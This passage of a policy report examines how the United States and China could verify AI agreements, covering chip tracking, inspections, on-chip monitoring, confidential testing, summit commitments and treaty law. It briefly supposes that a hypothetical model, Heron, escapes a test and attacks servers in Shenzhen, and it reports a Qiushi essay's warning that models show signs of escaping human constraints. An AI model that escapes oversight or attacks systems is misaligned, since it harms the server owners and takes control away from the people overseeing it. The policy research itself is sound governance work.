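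Officials could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think checks on the location, user and use of exported chips are feasible within about a year, and could also help monitor an international agreement. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes a US bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require location checks on advanced American chips. These checks would not cover chips made in China unless Chinese manufacturers took part.

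A registry would show each country how much computing power the other has and perhaps where to target it in an attack. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than details of how companies use their chips, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Each side can use satellites to look for unregistered chips without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one.

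Whether that is good enough depends on the training limit. The table uses the same assumption as before, that each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| H100s at the site | Can satellites find it? | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ operations (Heron) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, unless the owner conceals it well | 7 hours | 3 days | 3 months |
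| 10,000 | Usually, without concealment | 3 days | 1 month | 2.4 years |
| 1,000 | Rarely | 1 month | 10 months | 24 years |
| 100 | No | 10 months | 8 years | 240 years |

A secret attempt to train another Heron would therefore need a site that satellites have a good chance of finding. But training at a site that looks ordinary from above could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement within about a month.

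Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult. Both have co-written proposals for international limits on AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily sites could be hidden. But their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

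Electricity records could help inspectors find data centres, which draw roughly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters and paper mills do too, so inspectors could mistake them for data centres. The inspecting country would also have to trust the other country's utilities to provide accurate records.

Insiders may be a better source of evidence of violations. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%, compared with 26% if 30 people knew. But a government could keep the group small and watch its members closely, and fewer people will need to know as AI takes over more of the programming.

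### Inspections and their precedents in arms control

Arms control treaties have usually combined a country's own surveillance with inspections on the ground. Scher and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces and New START treaties between the US and Moscow as precedents for using "national technical means", such as each side's own satellites. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them. A similar promise not to disguise data centres would make satellite images more useful for checking an AI agreement, since concealment would itself be a violation.

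Scher and colleagues also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can request a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it, so the accused country cannot block it alone. An AI body with only two members could provide the same protection only if a request by either country were enough to start an inspection.

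The International Atomic Energy Agency compares countries' records of nuclear material with what its inspectors find, and uses cameras to watch sites between visits. It also checks buildings during construction for hidden rooms and pipes. Inspectors could do much the same at a data centre by counting chips, checking seals and making sure nobody had removed equipment. Of the six verification methods in the study, Ansari rates only physical inspection as ready now.

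Chips training a forbidden model look the same as chips running a model for customers. A developer could also finish a training run and move the weights elsewhere before inspectors arrived. Radiation helps inspectors find nuclear material, but chips and weights emit nothing similar. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work. Inspections are therefore most useful for confirming what a government has declared and for following up tips.

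### Monitoring what chips do

Inspectors could use devices inside or beside the chips to monitor what happens between visits. Ansari describes three ways to count a chip's operations. The cheapest adapts the H100's existing counters, but Nvidia built those for debugging, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify them. Another design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. They would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but no single barrier would protect them. The third seals the chip in a case with a separate processor that checks everything going in or out. The case is easier to defend but would create a single point of failure. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules and sealed processors for international ones.

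Devices outside the chips could be easier to trust because both governments could examine the designs, and some versions could be added to existing data centres. Network taps would copy data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. Baker and colleagues warn that the best taps would require manufacturers to redesign nearby hardware, and that precise monitoring might require one device for every chip, which would mean millions in total.

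Sensors also have a margin of error. If power readings could account for only 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s, the equivalent of 5,000 chips could do other work unnoticed, which is enough to finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in two months.

Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared training run. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, train from one copy to the next on computers both sides trusted, and see whether the results matched the developer's saved copies. If the developer had faked 10% of the intervals, inspectors who repeated 30 would catch at least one fake 96% of the time. If it had faked only 1%, the chance would fall to 26%. Researchers have not yet shown that a developer couldn't fabricate records that pass this check.

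Checks would also sometimes fail when nobody had cheated. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that a failed check does not reveal whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that changed one digit or a software mistake. With 10,000 checks a day and a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, inspectors would get one false alarm a day on average. The agreement would collapse if they treated every alarm as cheating, but if they dismissed them all, a real cheat could claim a malfunction. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then moving to closer inspection, a temporary pause or partial penalties only if doubts remain.

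### Testing a model without handing it over

Confidential computing could let Chinese testers examine Heron without giving them a copy. The developer would supply the encrypted model and the testers would supply encrypted questions. Both sides would first inspect the program that runs the model on the questions, and security features in the hardware would prevent the computer from running anything else. The computer would then release a short, digitally signed result, such as "pass" or "fail". If the result included Heron's hash, officials could check it against the weights the developer later published.

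The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Ansari adds that, as of April 2026, the versions for AI chips could not protect a job spread across several chips, which rules out using them for most work on a frontier model.

For hosted models, similar technology could record which model answered each request. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University favours tamper-evident records of this kind, and says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of some narrow claims, but Ansari reports that such proofs remain too inefficient to check an entire frontier training run.

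Even perfect verification that Heron passed a confidential test would not prove that the test's questions could reveal every serious danger. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims governments now want to rely on. It treats evidence about the model itself separately from checks on the chips and buildings around it.

### The joint US-China paper

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper on verification by 12 researchers from China and the West. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine past cooperation for lessons about what the two countries could and could not do together. They see verification as a way for each country to make safety commitments with more confidence that the other is keeping its own. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* makes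 a similar argument and cites nuclear verification as a precedent.

Shih and colleagues then examine how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, officials could verify that the weights on sale have the same hash as the weights that passed a particular test, but nobody can directly verify a promise that Heron is "safe". Checking specific claims also limits what each side has to reveal.

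The joint paper discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Of the methods above, inspections fit most naturally under oversight, confidential tests under proof, and chip monitoring under infrastructure. Each approach makes up for gaps in the others. For instance, a hash can show that two files match, but it takes an inspector or an informant to find a file that nobody declared.

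Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. This could matter as much as the choice of method. If American engineers alone designed a monitoring device, China would have good reason to suspect a hidden way to steal data, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese device. If the two countries built and attacked prototypes together, each would have a chance to find such flaws before either installed anything.

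The paper cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry. It is meant as a basis for dialogue and for preparing for more capable AI. It shows that Chinese and Western researchers can agree on what to study, but it does not commit either government to anything.

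### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's study, published in April 2026, rates the readiness of 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It also considers how well each would suit domestic rules, an agreement between two countries, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by companies.

The methods a treaty most needs are the least developed. A national regulator can already use cloud companies' billing records or order those companies to cut off a customer. Counting operations inside chips, proving how a developer trained a model and building off-switches into hardware all need more research. For an agreement between two countries, Ansari favours location tracking, export controls, limits on chipmaking equipment and chips that can report on their own software. Some of these already exist, but the United States imposes export controls on China,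 and they would not help China check US compliance.

Ansari uses an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip devices, and that putting them into wide use would take another four years. If work began now, they would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks chip production could become too dispersed to control as early as 2032 or as late as 2036, so there is little time to spare.

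The devices would not have to be unbreakable. A government with a good laboratory could open and alter a chip, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering, so inspectors can discover an attack afterwards. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture is more worrying because it would affect every chip produced.

The ratings are one author's reading of public research, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic. It concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and could verify some agreements with existing hardware. The estimates may differ partly because Ansari's timetable requires companies to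 replace their chips, while devices outside the chips could work with those already installed. The longer timetable matters much less for a release rule, which could begin with hashes, public testing and inspections.

### Whether better algorithms will defeat chip-based checks

All chip-based checks assume that training a dangerous model takes a lot of chips, but this becomes less true as algorithms improve. If the number of operations needed fell as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate computing costs fall, after four years a developer could match Heron with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would rarely identify, could then train such a model in three months instead of 24 years.

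Developers could also spread training across many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier. Another gap is that a company could train a large model it never releases, distil it into a smaller one below the compute threshold, and sell the smaller one without applying for approval.

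In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that a panel of experts lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on broad ability tests with less computation than before. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would extend it to smaller sites, which are the hardest to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that registered chips remain under observation however low the threshold falls. If every new chip were registered, the only hidden chips would be those missed at the start, which would gradually wear out and become outdated. This is a good reason to start a registry early, even before anyone agrees on a training limit.

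Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep a given ability out of reach forever. They think it could be used to monitor the most advanced models long enough for people to prepare defences before others can cheaply build models with the same ability. If preparing defences took longer than expected, governments could also restrict chip production or large experiments on new algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check limits on research itself, but notes that such work could also guide people trying to evade them. Checking what researchers are working on would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

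A release rule is less vulnerable to all of this because officials can test a public model's abilities no matter how its developer trained it. If the rule covered models by test score as well as by computation, the distilled model would need approval too. The rule would offer little protection against a small group that trained a dangerous model cheaply and published the weights anonymously, since officials would discover the model only after people had begun to copy it.

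## Whether the United States and China would join

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let an outside body refuse the release of an AI model. In 2026 the two governments committed in writing to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents. Officials have also spoken of "guardrails" and of human control over military AI, but so far these are only reported remarks.

### What the two governments have agreed

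The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, since the diplomats and White House officials who ran the talks had neither technical expertise nor authority over frontier models.

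Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of their May summit in Beijing, but Washington issued no matching statement at the time. The two governments' accounts also differed on Iran and North Korea. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the White House claimed agreement on both, which Chinese statements did not affirm. Relying on a commitment that only one side reports is therefore risky.

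The September summit in Washington produced firmer evidence, because both governments confirmed the results in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council "in November 2026". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

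Neither passage defines "incident" or sets a deadline for reporting one. Suppose Heron, the imaginary American model that can write cyberattacks, broke out of a test and attacked servers in Shenzhen. US officials could use the channel to warn Beijing, but China could not use it to delay Heron's launch.

The evidence from the November meeting in Shenzhen is weaker. Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as a settled agreement but lists no guardrails. In the Chinese state news agency's Russian-language account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI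 under human control, which is China's stated position rather than a joint commitment.

The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Even if the two countries signed it, it would not cover the sale of a commercial model like Heron.

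| Subject | US account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Confirmed in writing | Confirmed in writing | Formal commitment to talk |
| Incident channel (September) | Confirmed in writing | Confirmed in writing | Formal commitment to set one up |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's remark | Xi's call for coordination and human control | No published terms |
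| Humans in military AI decisions (November) | Bessent's remark | No written confirmation | Reported agreement |
| Outside authority over releases | Trump rejects global regulation | No offer to accept it | No agreement |

### China's position

The Chinese government already has considerable power over releases at home. Companies that offer generative AI services must go through a filing and registration system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires security assessments from developers of large language models. Chinese officials are therefore familiar with the idea of keeping a model off the market. But the agency also polices online content, so its approval does not necessarily mean that anyone has tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Asia Society finds that China, like the United States, has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

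China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up work on AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). China could adopt these national rules without accepting any foreign say over its companies.

Chinese official publications have also begun to discuss extreme risks openly. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong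 post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials can now take this danger seriously in public, but much weaker evidence that they would accept an international licence. A government that fears losing control of AI might tighten its own control instead.

For technical talks, China has the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that it unveiled in February 2025. Members include Tsinghua University's AI governance institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Several members test models, but the network itself does not. It could supply experts for a joint body but could not order a Chinese company to withhold a model.

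The most detailed proposals come from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a Chinese government event. Researchers posted two of its reports to a preprint archive in November 2026, though the older is dated November 2025. Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led both. The contributors include Chinese companies, state-linked institutes and foreign academics, so the reports show what is acceptable among Chinese experts rather than what the government has decided.

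*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) proposes a platform under the United Nations with a mandate from the General Assembly. The platform would set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". International conventions could gradually create duties for member states. An appendix lists "halting model deployment" among the joint responses to an emergency.

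The emergency power is the closest either report comes to outside authority over releases. But it would be used only once a crisis had begun, whereas an authorising body would examine every frontier model before release. The report's precedent for this power is the World Health Organization's emergency committee, whose advice leads to recommendations that governments are legally free to ignore.

The newer report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), makes more modest proposals. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the possible harm would be widespread and hard to reverse. Internationally, it proposes joint evaluations, verification and incident reporting, while "allowing different governance systems to coexist". It does not propose a body that could refuse a release, and states that it does not represent any country's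 position.

China's government has its own plans for international institutions, including a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which Xi Jinping promoted in November 2025. On this evidence, China would probably be far more willing to accept shared standards under the United Nations, or in a body it helped to found, than to give the United States a vote on Chinese models.

### Opposition and distrust in the United States

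Trump has stated his position more explicitly than Xi. At the United Nations in September, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

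His administration also opposes a mandatory licence at home, so he has little reason to accept an international one. But the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users and had OpenAI limit a launch. It seems to object more to fixed rules and foreign control than to government power over models. A later president could take a different view.

American distrust of Beijing would probably outlast this administration. Asia Society points to Chinese cyber operations against US infrastructure, distillation of American models and theft of intellectual property. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, which officials in Washington can easily read as an attempt to obtain American technology. Beijing, in turn, sees American AI companies as part of the US security apparatus because they work with their government.

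Heron would be a difficult first case, since tests of its ability to write cyberattacks could reveal how each country attacks and defends networks. Biological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to gain such weapons. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since April 2024.

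Chip controls add to the distrust. The new US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Ng reports that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Looser controls are an obvious US offer in return for Chinese limits, but they would also help Chinese developers catch up if the agreement failed.

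### Agencies able to carry out a deal

Bessent's trade negotiations with China produced the AI dialogue, but he has only a small staff for it, and the Treasury does not traditionally play a major role in AI policy. The National Security Agency has technical expertise, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for talks with China.

CAISI, the federal centre that tests models, would be the natural technical counterpart, but it cannot license models or control their release. Its position is also insecure. According to Asia Society, in April the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of earlier work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations while they implemented the new executive order. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that an agreement with CAISI would last.

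China has a similar problem. Its foreign ministry can negotiate, but it cannot direct the military, the security services or the economic planning agency.

These problems are easier to solve than distrust. Congress could fund CAISI and give it legal authority, and China's leaders could name a lead agency. But neither government is likely to do so for a body it does not want to join.

### Senate consent and US law

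A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. That is hard for any arms control agreement to get. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, but approved New START with Russia in 2010 by 71 to 26.

Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles. This needs a majority in each house, although opponents in the Senate can usually force a 60-vote threshold. Alternatively, a president can make a political commitment without a vote, as Barack Obama did with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The next president can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018.

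Even a ratified treaty might not be enough to stop Heron. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that decisions countries had made under an ozone treaty after the United States ratified it were political commitments, which American judges could not enforce as law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court similarly held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in the United States.

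An authorising body would regularly make new decisions, so Congress would probably have to pass a law telling a US agency to enforce them. Opponents could challenge the law for giving foreign officials power over American companies. A legally safer version would require the agency to consider the body's findings but make its own decision. However, if the agency could overrule the body's refusal to authorise a model, the body would only be giving advice.

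### A two-country start or a wider body

In September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Aguirre counts 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway.

The call shows that support for international oversight extends well beyond campaign groups, but it does not specify who could refuse a release. Mandatory testing alone does not stop a launch, and a standards-setting body may have no power over an individual model. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants national governments to go further by requiring licences before both development and release, and by barring companies from their markets if they fail basic safety requirements.

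The 22 countries could shut companies out of their markets without American or Chinese consent. If enough of them refused to let Heron's developer sell access there, the company would have a strong reason to fix its safeguards. This would do little to control published weights, which people in those countries could still download.

The main argument for starting with the United States and China is that they have most of the world's AI computing power and the most capable models. Two governments can also negotiate faster than the UN's 193 member states. Since Trump rejects global regulation, a UN body created soon would probably begin without the United States, whose companies lead the field.

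The objection is that a two-country body would make decisions for people it does not represent. The United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's population. If they approved Heron and criminals used it against hospitals in Kenya, Kenyans would suffer from a decision they had no part in. If they refused a useful open-weight model, researchers in poorer countries would lose it without having had a vote. The two members could also keep the best models for themselves.

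The World Internet Conference also objects that bilateral and regional deals have weakened international rules. This argument is partly self-interested, since China can expect more allies at the United Nations than in talks with only the United States. But China has agreed to bilateral talks, so its support for the United Nations does not rule out starting with just the two countries.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, is a useful precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated it in less than two weeks and opened it to all countries, and more than 100 signed. A small group can evidently write a treaty that others want to join. But France and China stayed out and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. A single country outside an AI agreement could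 do more damage than they did by publishing a dangerous model's weights.

Starting with only the United States and China therefore looks more practical, but the agreement should include terms for admitting new members. Other countries could also send the body evidence about a model and see the reasons for each decision, except for details that would help attackers. This would make abuse harder to hide, although these countries would still have less say than the two members.

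### Smaller steps

Governments and experts have proposed several steps that require less trust than a shared veto. Asia Society expects a process lasting at least one to two years to produce technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty. Foreign policy experts likewise have low expectations for binding common rules.

Shared tests are one option. The World Internet Conference suggests that countries start by exchanging methods, move on to joint evaluations, and only later explore whether they could recognise each other's results. American and Chinese testers might then agree that Heron's safeguards fail half the time. That would make the danger harder to deny, but Heron's developer could still release the model.

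Incident reports would build on the September agreement. Economic officials from the two countries had already discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The newer World Internet Conference report adds common reporting forms, specialist contacts, response deadlines and reports of near misses. A report of a near miss during testing could lead a government to intervene before release. But most reports would arrive after a model was in use, too late to recall any published weights.

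Matching national rules would come closest to an authorising body. If both governments required the same tests and refused models that failed them, a dangerous model would face a similar barrier in each country, and no foreign official would have a vote. The two governments would still need to check each other's compliance, and each would make the final decision about its own companies. If the United States approved Heron despite a failed test, China could block it only within China.

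This option also depends on powers that many national governments lack. In the newer report's assessment of 24 countries, only about a fifth had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. China already requires assessments before public launch, though not necessarily of catastrophic risks. The United States has no standing licensing requirement for China to match, so Congress would have to create one first.
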